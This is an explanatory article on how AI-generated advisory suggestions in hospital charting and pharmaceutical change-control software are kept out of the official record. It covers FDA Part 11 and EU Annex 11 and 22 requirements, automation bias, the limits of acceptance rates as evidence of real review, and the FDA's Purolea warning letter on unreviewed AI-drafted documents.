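# Advisory AI suggestions in regulated software: how they are kept out of the system of record, and what happens when people accept them uncritically

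## What an advisory suggestion is and how it differs from a record

An advisory suggestion is software output that proposes an entry or an action but changes nothing in an organisation's official records until a person acts on it. Software makers now build AI features that produce these suggestions into products for hospitals, drug manufacturers and insurers. A feature might suggest a diagnosis for a patient's chart or, in a drug manufacturer's files, an "impact item" naming something that a planned process change will affect. A person with the right authority then accepts, edits or rejects the suggestion. Vendors and regulators often say this arrangement has a "human in the loop", meaning that someone must review an output before it takes effect.

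A suggestion that passes that review can enter the system of record, the authoritative store that an organisation and its regulators rely on for a given kind of information. A hospital may hold a patient's allergies in the chart, in a pharmacy database and in old referral letters. If the hospital has made the chart its system of record, staff go by the chart when the copies disagree. A drug maker's change-control file has the same standing for changes to a regulated product or process. An inspector who wants to know why a mixing temperature went up two years ago, and who agreed to it, must be able to find the answer in that file.

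### Why an entry needs an author and a date

Inspectors rarely see the events they judge and instead rely on records made months earlier, so regulators set requirements for those records. For American drug makers, the main requirements are in *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (eCFR, 1997), a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule that the industry calls Part 11. It sets the criteria under which the FDA treats electronic records as trustworthy and generally equivalent to paper.

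Under Part 11, a company must limit access to authorised people and keep an audit trail, which is a secure, computer-generated log of the date and time of every action that creates, modifies or deletes a record. A correction may not hide the earlier entry. An electronic signature belongs to one individual, and nobody else may reuse it. The signed record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval or authorship.

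The FDA wrote *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP*, its guidance on manufacturing records, after its inspectors found a growing number of lapses. According to FDAnews' summary, *FDA Releases Data Integrity Guidance in Q&A Format*, data should be attributable, legible, recorded at the time of the event, original (or a true copy) and accurate. The industry calls these criteria ALCOA.

American hospitals work under similar conditions. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that sets the terms on which hospitals take part in Medicare, requires every chart entry to be complete, dated, timed and authenticated by the person responsible for the service (CMS, 2020). *Revised Appendix A, "Interpretive Guidelines for Hospitals"* (CMS, 2009), which contains the agency's instructions to its hospital inspectors, explains that entries must be timed because many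 treatments and assessments depend on the interval since the last one. For example, if nobody noted when a patient last had a painkiller, the next nurse cannot know whether another dose is safe.

A suggestion meets none of these conditions when it first appears, since no person has yet taken responsibility for it. It could still be regulated, because Part 11 defines an electronic record as any digital text, graphics or data that a computer system creates or stores, and a suggestion on a screen would fit that definition. But Part 11 applies only to records that FDA regulations require or that companies submit to the agency. Whether a drug maker must treat its stored suggestions as regulated records therefore depends on whether another FDA rule requires it to keep them.

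### From data to entry

Suppose a hospital uses software that searches charts for diagnoses nobody has written down. It finds two blood tests from one patient, taken four months apart, that put the kidneys' filtration rate at 52 and then 49. Doctors generally diagnose chronic kidney disease when the rate stays below 60 for at least three months. The software produces a line of text proposing "chronic kidney disease, stage 3a" for the problem list, the chart's running list of the patient's conditions.

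The software cannot read scanned letters, so it did not take into account one from another hospital. That letter shows that the patient was badly dehydrated on the day of the second test, which can temporarily lower the result.

For now the line is in a proposal store, which holds suggestions separately from the chart. A careful design stores the text with the two test results it came from and the time it was generated, and marks it as pending. Deleting the whole store would not change the chart.

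The next morning a doctor opens the chart, and a panel beside the problem list shows the suggestion with buttons to accept, edit or reject it. The chart itself is still unchanged. But the doctor has now read a diagnosis she might not have thought of, and she may avoid a certain drug because of it without pressing a button. The word "advisory" describes only the suggestion's effect on the record, so an advisory suggestion can still affect the patient.

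If she rejects it, the store marks it as rejected and the chart stays the same. If she ignores it, the chart should also stay the same. Under its hospital guidance, CMS does not accept a failure to disapprove an entry within a set period as authentication. A product that turned pending suggestions into chart entries after 48 hours without a response would break that rule. The guidance is old but still current on this point, since CMS's *Revisions to the State Operations Manual (SOM) Appendix A* (2026) does not list it among the changed sections.

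If she accepts, the application checks that she has permission to edit the problem list, writes the line there under her name and logs the action. The suggestion is now part of the record rather than advice, even though its wording may be unchanged and the scanned letter is still unread. A pharmacist may now reduce a dose because of it, and the same software may later treat it as an established fact and base further suggestions on it.

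The entry's timestamp is the time when the suggestion was accepted. CMS asks practitioners to date and time their signature separately even where a document already carries a date, because the printed date may not show when anyone reviewed it. A heart tracing, for example, is printed with the time it was made. Software may likewise generate a suggestion at 3 a.m. that a doctor accepts at 10 a.m., and only the later time shows when a person took responsibility for it. Neither the CMS guidance on chart entries nor Part 11 requires the finished entry to show that software proposed the wording. Unless the designers choose to keep a record of that, an accepted suggestion looks the same as a line the doctor typed.

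Designers can also blur the boundary unintentionally. A form might open with a suggested diagnosis already filled in, so that a doctor who saves the page for some other reason saves the diagnosis too. A simple way to check a product is to test whether a suggestion reaches the record when the user does nothing specific about it, because a suggestion that does is not advisory.

### Three claims inside "human in the loop"

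The phrase "human in the loop" combines three separate claims: that the software cannot write to the record, that nothing enters the record without an act by a named person, and that this act reflects real judgement. People often wrongly treat evidence for one as evidence for all three.

Permissions determine whether the software can write to the record. Engineers can give the AI component an account that can read the chart but not change it. They also have to look for indirect write paths, such as a spreadsheet that the component can edit and another program imports into the chart every night. An auditor can test these restrictions by listing the routes, trying each one with the component's credentials and confirming that the system blocks it. The law already requires similar controls for individuals. Part 11 requires checks that only authorised individuals can alter a record, and CMS requires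 hospitals to ensure that unauthorised individuals cannot alter patient records.

Keeping AI out of the record and tying each entry to a named person are separate tasks. A ward could shut the AI out of the chart and still let six nurses share one login, so nobody could establish which of them accepted a suggestion. Conversely, software may have full write access and wait for a click only because of a setting, in which case one careless configuration change removes the need for a person's approval. For signatures that do not rely on biometrics such as fingerprints, Part 11 requires at least two components, such as an identification code and a password. Companies must also administer those signatures so that nobody can use another person's without the help of at least one accomplice. For hospitals, CMS expects each author to take a specific action to verify that an entry is theirs, or that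 they are responsible for it, and that it is accurate.

Access controls can't ensure that a record is accurate. Two doctors might both receive the kidney suggestion. One opens the scanned letter, sees the dehydration, orders a repeat test and accepts the diagnosis a week later when the new result confirms it. The other accepts it within a second, between two patients. Both charts end up with the same entry, with a genuine name and a correct time, so neither the permissions nor the signature shows which doctor checked.

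Some rules come closer to requiring judgement than this. CMS forbids "auto-authentication", in which a practitioner signs an entry that they cannot review, perhaps because nobody has transcribed it yet. This ensures that the practitioner could have read the entry, though not that they did. Part 11 calls for system checks that enforce the order of steps where appropriate. A drug maker could use such a check to keep the accept button inactive until the reviewer has opened the source documents, but a hurried reviewer could open and close them without reading. Part 11 also requires written policies that hold people responsible for what they do under their signatures, but the stated aim is to deter falsification, and a careless approval is not falsification. After a full sign-in, a person who signs several records in one continuous session needs only one credential for each further signature.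 That is sensible for an analyst signing forty laboratory results, but it also lets a reviewer approve forty AI suggestions quickly.

Doctors and quality managers signed things unread long before AI, and the law has always relied on a named person to answer for the result rather than testing that person's judgement. But someone who writes an entry from scratch has to consult at least some of the facts, and a ready-made suggestion removes that work. Hospitals met a milder version of the problem with order sets, standard lists of tests and drugs from which a doctor ticks what the patient needs. CMS allows them only if the medical staff and the heads of nursing and pharmacy have approved the set in advance, if it follows recognised evidence-based guidelines, and if the same people review it regularly. A new AI suggestion for a single patient has had no such scrutiny, and the doctor is the first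 person to see it, so far more depends on whether she reads it properly.

Evidence of judgement therefore has to come from watching how people review. Logs help a little, since they can show how long a suggestion stayed open. Acceptance rates are hard to interpret, because a rate of 98% could come from excellent software or from reviewers who have stopped reading. To tell which, someone has to know which suggestions were wrong and count how many of these the reviewers corrected or rejected. Researchers have measured this detection rate in experiments with doctors. ECA's *What is "Human-in-the-Loop"?* explains that under the European Union's draft rules on AI in drug manufacturing, a company whose staff use a model to inform decisions should monitor their training and the consistency of their performance, as it would for any other manual task.

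### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output instead of checking for oneself. It leads to errors of commission and omission. A commission error is acting on a wrong suggestion, as when a driver follows the satnav into a one-way street despite a no-entry sign in plain view. An omission error is missing something because the software didn't flag it, as when someone types "form" for "from" and sends the letter because the spell-checker underlined nothing.

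The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. By the 1990s cockpit computers were calculating fuel-efficient routes, navigating, and detecting and diagnosing faults, and psychologists began to ask how this affected pilots' vigilance. The term was in use by 1996, when it appeared in the subtitle of *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, a paper by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues from NASA's Ames Research Center. *Automation Bias*, a study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues of airline-style "glass cockpits", where screens replace dials, gave what became the standard definition. It described errors that arise when people use automated cues as a mental shortcut, or "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

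The shortcut is often reasonable. Skitka noted in *Automation*, her final report to NASA on the research programme, that automated aids are generally accurate and that industries introduced them to reduce human error. She was concerned that they might also create new kinds of error and new opportunities for it. Writers on other professions have since adopted the vocabulary. In *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, van Zyl (2026) applies the same two categories to clinicians who follow incorrect AI advice despite having information that contradicts it, or who fail to act because the AI did not prompt them.

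An accept button gives some protection against commission errors, because an attentive doctor can see the wrong kidney diagnosis on the screen and reject it. It doesn't protect against omission errors, because if the software misses a dangerous combination of drugs, no suggestion appears for the doctor to reject.

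## Suggesting an impact item in a change-control record

When drug and device makers replace a part or a supplier, they must put the change through change control. *AI in Change Management*, by Gangadhara and Matern, describes this as a systematic process of proposing, evaluating, approving, implementing and verifying changes. The evaluation includes an impact assessment, in which an assessor lists everything the change affects and what the company must do about it. Each entry in the list is an impact item, and if the assessor omits one, nobody is assigned that task.

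In an invented example, a company makes an injectable medicine that heat would destroy, so it sterilises the liquid by filtering it through a membrane with pores too small for bacteria to pass through. The filter's supplier is closing its factory, so an engineer opens change record CC-417 to switch to another supplier's filter with the same pore size.

The new membrane may behave differently with this medicine, even though the change looks like a like-for-like swap. According to Bioprocess Online (2024), a manufacturer has to show that a sterilising filter removes microorganisms from the medicine, is not damaged by the medicine, and does not soak up the active substance. The manufacturer also has to assess what migrates out of the filter into the product, and have a non-destructive test that verifies the filter's retention. According to Filtration + Separation's *When to consider revalidating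 the performance of sterilising grade filters*, any change of product, filter or process should lead the manufacturer to assess whether to revalidate the step, which means proving again by testing that it works.

Overnight, an AI feature reads CC-417 and proposes one impact item: "Revalidate the sterilising step: repeat the bacterial retention test with the new filter." The proposal is correct. The company needs to let its assessor, Osei, add that line to the record on her own authority, and to block every other route by which the AI's text could enter it.

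### What vendors offer

Several companies sell features of this kind. *CQ.AI for Change* (2026), the help guide for ComplianceQuest's quality-management software, describes suggestions for a change's title, category, description and justification, and for the answers to its impact-assessment questions. The software bases these suggestions on the user's entries, the company's definitions of its change categories and similar past changes, and shows an explanation with each. Ketryx's *Change Impact Assessment* describes compliance software for medical-device makers that identifies the requirements, tests and documents a change affects. The team approves, refines or rejects the software's recommendations inside the platform. In a white paper from the software vendor IQVIA, Gangadhara and Matern include sterilisation among the validations that AI could recommend repeating, so the filter example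 is close to the uses the industry is considering.

A related product more clearly separates accepting a suggestion from changing the assessment. ServiceNow's *Accept or dismiss recommendations for regulatory alert impacted policies* describes compliance software in which AI suggests which company policies a new regulation affects. An analyst accepts the relevant suggestions and then marks the corresponding business areas as impacted.

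Ketryx promises customers in *AI Agents* that no change ships until they approve the agent's recommended changes. This establishes that the product has an approval step, but it does not rule out the AI having write access.

### Keeping the proposal outside the record

Neither the American nor the European rules on computerised records mention AI suggestions, so designers have to apply the general requirements. The American rules are in Part 11, which has no special provision for AI in the eCFR version current in August 2026. The European counterpart is the European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), guidance on computer systems within the EU's rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP). Regulators were still revising it on 25 November 2026, when the trade site Pharmaceutical Online published *How Roche Is Building A Unified Data Governance Launchpad*, an interview with staff at the drug maker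 Roche. The 2011 text therefore still applies. PIC/S, an international scheme of medicines inspectorates, prepared the consultation draft with the EU's inspectors. That draft, also titled *Annex 11*, shows where the rules may go.

A sound design begins by giving the AI component a read-only account, known as a service identity, that can open change records, validation reports and procedures. Part 11 and Annex 11 both require access limits, and under Annex 11 companies should also log every creation, change and cancellation of an access right. If an administrator gives the AI account write access during a repair and forgets to remove it, an inspector can use the log to find out who granted it and when. The PIC/S draft would go further by limiting each user to the access their job requires.

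Some integrations give the software a person's permissions instead. Drug companies keep regulated documents on Vault, a platform made by Veeva. Veeva's *Developer Features in 26R2* introduces long-lived access tokens that carry the permissions of whoever generated them. When an outside AI client such as Claude or Copilot connects to Vault, Veeva also uses the person's permissions to decide which agent actions the client can reach. The client can't exceed those permissions, but a quality manager's may be extensive. *Developer Features in 26R1* describes a toolkit with which customers can build agents that create, modify or remove data in Vault. A customer that wants a purely advisory feature on such a platform has to configure it that way.

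Part 11 calls, where appropriate, for checks that the device sending data or an instruction is a valid source. A company could apply this provision by having the record's server refuse all writes from the machine that runs the AI, even those with valid credentials.

The AI account needs write access only to the proposal store. For the filter, the stored proposal might look like this:

| Field | Invented example | What it is for |
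|---|---|---|
| Target record and version | CC-417, version 6 | Detects whether the record has changed since the AI read it |
| Proposed text | "Revalidate the sterilising step: repeat the bacterial retention test with the new filter" | Preserves the software's wording even if the assessor changes it |
| Sources | Change description, paragraph 2; validation report VR-112, version 3, page 8 | Lets the assessor check the reasoning against the documents |
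| Model version | Impact model 4.2, instructions 17 | Lets the company find every proposal from a faulty release |
| Status | Proposed | Shows whether anyone has dealt with it |

The sources field matters most to the assessor. A page number lets her check the claim in a minute, whereas she probably wouldn't search a two-hundred-page document if the field said only "See validation report." Gangadhara and Matern recommend requiring citations for AI output in regulatory documents to guard against invented content.

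They also advise companies to keep AI recommendations and people's overrides, with time stamps, to be ready for an audit. By contrast, Thomson Reuters sells accountants a checklist tool that lets users clear its AI results. According to the company's *Clear results of a disclosure review*, this removes the suggestion badges and the rationale but leaves the responses the user has already saved, without the evidence of where they came from. For change control, the simplest policy is to keep each proposal for as long as the change record itself, which is the minimum Part 11 already sets for audit trails.

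Every proposal starts as "proposed" and can become edited, accepted, rejected or expired. "Edited" means that the assessor has changed the wording in the store but has not yet accepted it, so the record is unaffected. A rejection should include a short reason, because the quality team learns something different about the software from "wrong product" than from "already covered by item 3". A proposal expires when the record closes, its target changes or a set time passes, and it can then no longer become an entry. In ComplianceQuest's complaints software, the AI recommends a complaint code with a similarity score, and the user clicks "Apply". According to ComplianceQuest (2026), there is a similar cut-off, as the recommendation does not appear once the complaint is closed.

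### From acceptance to signature

After Osei clicks "accept", the AI should play no further part. Working in Osei's session and with Osei's rights, the change-control application adds a new impact item to CC-417, marks the proposal as accepted and makes the audit-trail entry, all in a single operation. If any of the three steps fails, the application cancels all of them, since otherwise a power cut could leave an item in the record with no trace of who agreed to it. Annex 11 says that systems should record the identity of anyone "entering, changing, confirming or deleting data", with the date and time, and "confirming" fits the acceptance of a suggestion well.

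Before writing to the record, the application compares the version the AI read with the current one. The AI read version 6 of CC-417 on Monday night. On Tuesday the engineer added a second medicine that goes through the same filter, creating version 7. The retention test has to suit the product as well as the filter, and Filtration + Separation lists changes in a product's concentration and acidity among those that can require new tests. The AI's proposal is based on version 6, so if Osei accepts it on Wednesday, the record will contain a plausible item that omits the second medicine.

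So the application refuses, marks the proposal as expired and asks the AI to try again with version 7. It must compare the versions when it writes to the record, because a check that runs only when the page opens would miss an amendment the engineer saves while Osei is reading. It should also check the cited sources, in case somebody has replaced the validation report. Neither set of rules specifies this comparison, but Annex 11 calls for built-in checks on "correct and secure entry" where computer systems exchange data, as a proposal store and a change-control system do.

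Wednesday's log would then read roughly as follows. At 09:40 Osei tried to accept proposal P-88, and the application refused because the record had moved to version 7. At 09:42 the service account created P-91. At 09:50 Osei changed its wording to name both medicines, and at 09:51 she accepted it and the application created impact item 5. Part 11 plainly requires the last entry, because accepting the proposal created part of a regulated record. The others are extra, but an investigator would want them if the item turned out to be wrong.

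The log still doesn't record why Osei agreed. Annex 11 calls for a documented reason when someone changes or deletes GMP-relevant data, but not when someone creates it, so she would have to justify rewording item 5 next month but not accepting it today. A company can set a stricter rule. *Building Regulatory Confidence with Human-in-the-Loop AI in Paperless GMP Validation* (Amin, 2026) describes a pilot on a commercial platform for validating manufacturing software, in which experts had to accept, modify or reject each AI recommendation and add a comment. The system logged the suggestion, the decision and the notes, and the pilot ran in a sandbox away from live records. A required comment may still not explain the decision, because a reviewer in a hurry can type "agreed" every time.

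For critical data entered manually, Annex 11 also requires an additional accuracy check, either by a second person or by "validated electronic means". The safer reading is that a critical item needs this second check whether Osei typed it or accepted an AI suggestion. A company might count the software and the assessor as two checks, but the software produced the text, and if the assessor accepted it without reviewing it, nobody has checked it.

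In this design, Osei electronically signs the whole assessment when she has finished it, rather than each item, and a quality manager then approves the change. Part 11 requires a link between signature and record that nobody can break by ordinary means, such as copying the signature onto another document, and Annex 11 calls for a permanent link. Under the PIC/S draft, a signed record must either resist modification or clearly appear as unsigned after a change. An AI suggestion that arrives after Osei has signed therefore cannot become part of the signed version. Accepting it opens a new version, which needs a new signature.

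If software wrote most of the lines, "responsibility" describes Osei's position better than "authorship" among the meanings that Part 11 suggests for a signature. In ComplianceQuest's change process, the approver enters a comment and, where applicable, a password, then clicks "Approve" or "Reject", and the software logs the approval activity in the record's history (ComplianceQuest, 2026). The approving manager should see which lines software wrote, because an approver who sees fifteen neat impact items will naturally assume that a colleague thought of them. With a label such as "proposed by software, edited by Osei", he would know that he may be only the second person to look at the text.

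### Ways around the accept button

All of this fails if suggestions can reach the record by another route. Most such routes are conveniences that someone added to save clicks.

Pre-filled fields are the most common way to suggest an impact item. ComplianceQuest advertises on its product page that its AI "pre-populates" responses in the initial impact assessment from similar past changes, while in its help guide users review suggestions as they create or edit a change. The two descriptions are compatible, but a buyer would need to test whether "Save" also stores a pre-populated answer that nobody has touched.

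Pre-ticked boxes work the same way and can do more damage. Many impact assessments are questionnaires, with questions such as "Does this change affect a validated sterilisation step?" If the AI has pre-selected "No", the form shows a completed answer instead of a conspicuously empty box that might well have made Osei stop.

Tiptap makes components for building text editors, and its *Review AI-generated changes* documents two ways of handling AI edits. In one, the user previews a change and the editor applies it only after approval. In the other, the editor applies the change first, and the user reviews it afterwards and can revert it. Either is fine for a marketing brochure. But if a change-control form applies changes first and autosaves every thirty seconds, unreviewed text can be saved to the database before Osei has checked it, and any report that includes drafts will include that text.

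ProcessUnity, a vendor of risk-assessment software, lets users accept AI answers one at a time or all at once. Adobe's Workfront, a general tool for managing work requests rather than a regulated quality system, also offers "Accept all" and "Reject all" buttons. Adobe's *Auto-complete a request with data from previous requests* says that the software automatically accepts any unreviewed suggestions when the user submits the request. "Accept all" at least requires the user to click it, whereas acceptance on submission includes suggestions the user never noticed. Adobe's own example is a clinic's billing code, for which the risk may be tolerable. In a change record, the same feature would put impact items under the name of someone who had never read them.

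An administrator's settings can also mix AI suggestions with people's decisions. In the workplace-safety software that NAB's *Configuring a Suggestion Prompt* covers, the administrator chooses the "destination field" that the AI's answer will populate. The guide's example is a field whose name marks it as holding AI suggestions for immediate action, which keeps the advice apart from the actions that people have decided on. That separation depends on the setting rather than on the AI, so an administrator could remove it just by choosing the ordinary actions field from the menu. This risk illustrates why companies should make configuration changes only under a defined procedure, as set out in Annex 11.

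Other systems may also read the proposal store. A dashboard might count pending proposals as open impact items, or a scheduling program might turn them into laboratory tasks, so the retention test could be on somebody's calendar before Osei has seen the proposal. According to Ketryx's *Agents*, its agents can run on a schedule, and a company can make their results visible to everyone on a project and have them emailed. Colleagues may well act on those results. Ketryx's change-impact product can also put visual flags on affected items. This amounts to writing to the record if the software stores the flag with the item, but not if it only draws the flag on the screen.

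ComplianceQuest's AI draws on similar past changes, so an item that Osei accepts today can shape the suggestion a colleague sees next year. If the item was wrong, the software will present the mistake as company precedent.

One remedy is to enforce the rule at the boundary of the record. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends sorting an agent's actions by risk and having a gateway enforce the approval rules before the agent can act, rather than relying on documentation alone. For change control, the gateway would reject any impact item that does not come from a user's session. This would block scripts and stray access tokens, but not a pre-filled field, which comes from Osei's session and looks the same as if she had typed it.

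Pre-filled fields need to be tested through the user interface. A tester leaves a suggestion untouched, then saves the form, submits it, lets the session time out, closes the browser, waits for the overnight jobs and exports the record to check whether it contains the suggested text. The company should repeat the test after each software update because vendors often add convenience features.

### What a 97% acceptance rate can hide

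Suppose the company has closed all these routes and a person now reviews every suggestion. Its managers want to know whether the reviews are any good, and the number they have available is the acceptance rate.

In a hypothetical year, the AI makes 4,000 suggestions, and 200 of them (5%) are wrong. The assessors accept all 3,800 correct ones. They catch 60% of the wrong ones, correcting or rejecting 120, and accept the other 80. They therefore accept 3,880 of the 4,000 suggestions unchanged, or 97%.

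A perfect reviewer would have caught all 200 errors and accepted 95% of the suggestions, only five percentage points less than a reviewer who accepted everything without reading it. The difference shrinks as the software improves, because if only 1% of suggestions were wrong, a perfect reviewer would accept 99%.

In general, if *w* is the share of suggestions that are wrong and *d* is the detection rate, and reviewers accept everything that is correct, then

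acceptance rate = 1 − *w* × *d*.

That is one equation with two unknowns. A manager who sees 97% knows only that *w* × *d* is 3%, which fits very different situations:

| Share of suggestions that are wrong | Wrong suggestions | Caught by reviewers | Detection rate | Wrong items in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 120 | 120 | 100% | 0 |
| 5% | 200 | 120 | 60% | 80 |
| 10% | 400 | 120 | 30% | 280 |
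| 30% | 1,200 | 120 | 10% | 1,080 |

A manager who knew that 5% of the suggestions were wrong could not calculate the detection rate from the acceptance rate, because reviewers also reject correct suggestions. If they rejected 100 correct suggestions and 20 wrong ones out of 4,000, the acceptance rate would be 97%, and 180 errors would be in the record.

The company could have an independent assessor recheck 200 of the accepted items. In the example, about 2% of accepted items are wrong, so she should find about four errors. She could easily find one or eight by chance, which would suggest a total of anything from 20 to 155. A sample of that size would reveal a very high error rate, but it is too small to distinguish a good year from a mediocre one. The company could also plant known errors among the suggestions in a training copy of the system and count how many the assessors catch. This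 measures detection directly, though people who know they are being tested may read more carefully than usual.

Amin's pilot measured both how often experts accepted the AI's suggestions and how accurate their decisions were. In one project, the software proposed tests to match 180 software requirements. Experts accepted its first choice 63% of the time, edited it 28% of the time and rejected it 9% of the time. These percentages don't show whether the experts edited the right suggestions, though they are consistent with healthy scepticism. In the other project, experts graded the severity of deviations, which are departures from procedure, and Amin compared their grades with the quality team's consensus. Accuracy rose from 82% without the AI to 90% with it. This comparison is much better evidence of good review because it checks the experts' decisions against a reference, although the sample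 was only 120 records.

When Amin hid the "rationale cards" that gave the software's reasons during the pilot, acceptance fell by about 11 percentage points. Amin takes this as a sign that visible reasoning increases reviewers' confidence, which is probably right. But the cards might raise acceptance by helping experts recognise good suggestions, or by making any suggestion more persuasive, including a bad one. Distinguishing these effects would require counting the wrong suggestions that people accepted with and without the cards.

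The arithmetic so far also assumes that errors occur at random. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a case where they were systematic. A European client had built a tool that proposed risk ratings for deviations. Each rating looked reasonable, and the client's quality team approved them all. When Bhandari and the client compared several months of ratings by site, they found that one site's deviations were always rated medium or low. The model had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, whereas this site did packaging. It scored events low when it did not find words such as "sterile", and some of those events should have been rated high risk.

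An approver who saw those ratings one by one had little chance of spotting the pattern. A company can therefore miss an entire class of errors even if its assessors are well trained and have plenty of time. Grouping the suggestions by site, product and type of change every few months takes little effort, and in Bhandari's case it revealed the pattern that individual approval had missed. The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it was not trained on.

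### Impact items that the software never suggested

The 4,000 suggestions do not include the impact items that the AI missed. In the filter case, it proposed the retention test. Suppose it did not propose checking whether the new membrane absorbs the active ingredient, which would leave patients with a weaker dose. Osei could review the retention item correctly, accept it and sign, and the suggestion would count as a success in the acceptance rate despite the missing absorption check.

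These gaps may outnumber the errors. Ketryx advertises that its assistant helps teams identify "up to 80%" of affected areas in minutes. Even this vendor's best case leaves a fifth of them for people to find. If the 3,800 correct suggestions in the invented year are 80% of the items that belong in the records, the full number is 4,750, and the AI never suggested 950 of them. That is almost twelve times the 80 wrong items that got past the reviewers. A reviewer who judged every suggestion correctly, and so had the ideal acceptance rate of 95%, could still miss all 950.

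If the company's assessors have always forgotten to check adsorption, the records of past changes will not mention it, and an AI that learns from those records will have no precedent for suggesting it. People also have less reason to look for missing items when the AI's suggestions look more complete.

The company could expose the gaps by reversing the order of work. Osei would open CC-417 and save her own list of impact items before the application shows her the AI's proposals. A designer can use the sequence checks in Part 11 to lock the suggestions until Osei has saved her list. The application should keep that first list unchanged, though she may add to the assessment afterwards. It must also hide the results of scheduled analyses until she saves the list, or she may find the AI's answers in her inbox before she starts.

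Comparing the two lists then shows which items the AI missed. Suppose the assessors' own lists contain 3,000 correct items over the year, and the AI independently suggested 2,400 of them. The AI missed the other 600, which could not have been detected from the acceptance rate. The overlap also gives an estimate of how many items both the assessors and the AI missed. The AI found 80% of the items that the assessors listed. If it also found 80% of all items, its 3,800 correct suggestions imply a total of 4,750. The two lists together contain 4,400 different items, so about 350 appear on neither.

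This calculation, which ecologists also use to estimate fish populations from two catches, assumes that the two searches are independent. People and software probably find the same obvious items and overlook the same obscure ones, so a company should treat 350 as a minimum for the number of missing items.

Writing the list first takes time, and saving time is the main reason for buying the software. Ketryx advertises a reduction in manual effort of up to 70%, and a company using the software would lose some of that saving. It could require the list only for changes that affect sterility or dose and for a random tenth of the rest. Some assessors will also learn to type two obvious items and wait for the AI to supply the others, but their first lists will get shorter from one quarter to the next, which leaves evidence. In experiments with doctors, researchers have tested whether seeing the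 advice first changes what experts decide.

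## The Purolea warning letter and Europe's draft rules on AI in drug manufacturing

A change-control system like Osei's depends on reviewers who know enough to judge its suggestions. In October 2025, FDA investigators spent three days at Purolea Cosmetics Lab in Livonia, Michigan, which seems to have had no such reviewer. The company made homeopathic drugs, including products labelled for shingles and genital herpes. Its representatives told the investigators they had used AI agents to help comply with FDA regulations.

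According to FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter dated 2 April, AI agents created the company's drug specifications, procedures and master production or control records. A specification sets the limits a product must meet, and a master record holds the instructions staff follow for every batch. An error in either can affect every package the company sells.

The FDA found that Purolea had not adequately reviewed these documents, and cited a regulation that does not mention AI. Under eCFR's *§ 211.22 Responsibilities of quality control unit*, a drug maker's quality unit must approve or reject every procedure or specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. Outsourced Pharma (2026) calls the letter the first in which the FDA gave AI misuse its own section and treated it as a stand-alone deficiency. But the section follows directly from a numbered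 violation for the quality unit's failure to do its job, and the FDA could have made the same case about inadequately reviewed drafts from a consultant. BioPharm International's *What FDA's AI Warning Letter Tells Us About GMP Accountability* (2026) similarly concludes that the FDA applied existing duties to a new way of drafting.

### Unreviewed documents and a missing validation

Purolea exposed itself to commission errors by using the agents' documents without proper review, since any mistake in the text could become a manufacturing instruction. The FDA does not quote a wrong specification or procedure in the letter. Kalie Richardson, a lawyer interviewed in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026), described the AI-written material as "completely inaccurate", which goes further than the letter. The violation was the missing review, and would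 have been one even if every line had been correct.

The omission error is better documented. A company must carry out process validation before it distributes a drug, which means showing that its manufacturing process reliably produces a drug that meets its specification. Purolea had not done this. When the investigators pointed it out, the company replied that it did not know of the requirement because the AI agent had never mentioned it.

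An accept button would not have helped anyone notice an omission. An experienced quality manager reading the agents' procedures would have noticed that validation was missing, because she would already know what a drug maker has to do. Someone who had learned the rules from the agent could have read the same pages carefully and found nothing wrong. Eglovitch quotes Richardson as saying that "no one knows enough to know what AI is telling you is wrong".

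Not all of Purolea's problems came from AI. The FDA investigators saw insects, filth and leaves inside the facility, and a loading-dock door that opened the manufacturing area directly to the outside. The company released products without testing them for harmful microbes. It did not properly test its ingredients, including some at risk of containing a contaminant that has caused fatal poisonings elsewhere. Its quality unit had not ensured that anyone reviewed batch records before release, and two of its products were unapproved new drugs. A company run like this would probably have failed to check a human consultant's drafts too. We therefore can't infer much from the letter about how often AI drafting goes wrong in a competent company, though it is strong evidence of whom the FDA holds responsible when it does.

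Purolea has stopped making drugs. If it resumes and uses AI for manufacturing compliance, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". That wording covers advice as well as finished documents, so if an employee asks an agent whether a batch needs a certain test, the quality unit should clear the answer before the employee follows it.

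Even this condition applies only to what the agent produces, so it would not by itself have revealed the missing validation. In the same letter, the FDA told Purolea that it should hire a qualified consultant to audit its entire operation and check that its corrections work. That audit could reveal the missing validation, because an auditor starts from the legal requirements and can notice when something required is absent.

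BioPharm International recommends a similar discipline for AI drafting in general. Staff should assemble the approved sources, such as the current procedure, the product specification and the validation report, before the AI drafts anything. A subject expert then checks the draft against those sources and the site's actual process, and the quality unit decides whether to approve it. This order is useful because a draft can read well even when it describes a generic manufacturing step that doesn't suit the site's equipment, or leaves out a verification step. If Purolea had worked from a list of required sources, it might have noticed that it had no validation report before the agents began drafting.

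### What Europe has proposed

The FDA allows drug makers to draft critical documents with AI as long as qualified people review them. European regulators have proposed stricter rules in *Annex 22*, a draft supplement to Annex 11 that the European Commission and PIC/S released for consultation in July 2025. It covers AI in "critical" applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

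In those applications, a company could use only static, deterministic models. A static model does not learn while in use, and a deterministic one always gives the same output for the same input. A camera system that sorts cracked vials from sound ones can meet both conditions. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots and most writing assistants, usually vary their answers to the same input. Under the draft, they and other generative AI "should not be used in critical GMP applications". Companies may use them in non-critical work, as long as qualified and trained staff are always responsible for making sure the output suits its purpose.

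Under the draft, human approval does not seem to move a use out of the critical category. Sections 3.3 and 10.5 contain rules for models that only inform a human decision, and these rules are among the requirements for critical applications. This counts against the argument a vendor might make that an advisory feature is never critical because a person makes the decision. If that reading is right, a company should not use a language model to propose impact items for Osei's sterilising filter, however well it designs the accept button. It could use one for non-critical work, such as drafting an internal newsletter.

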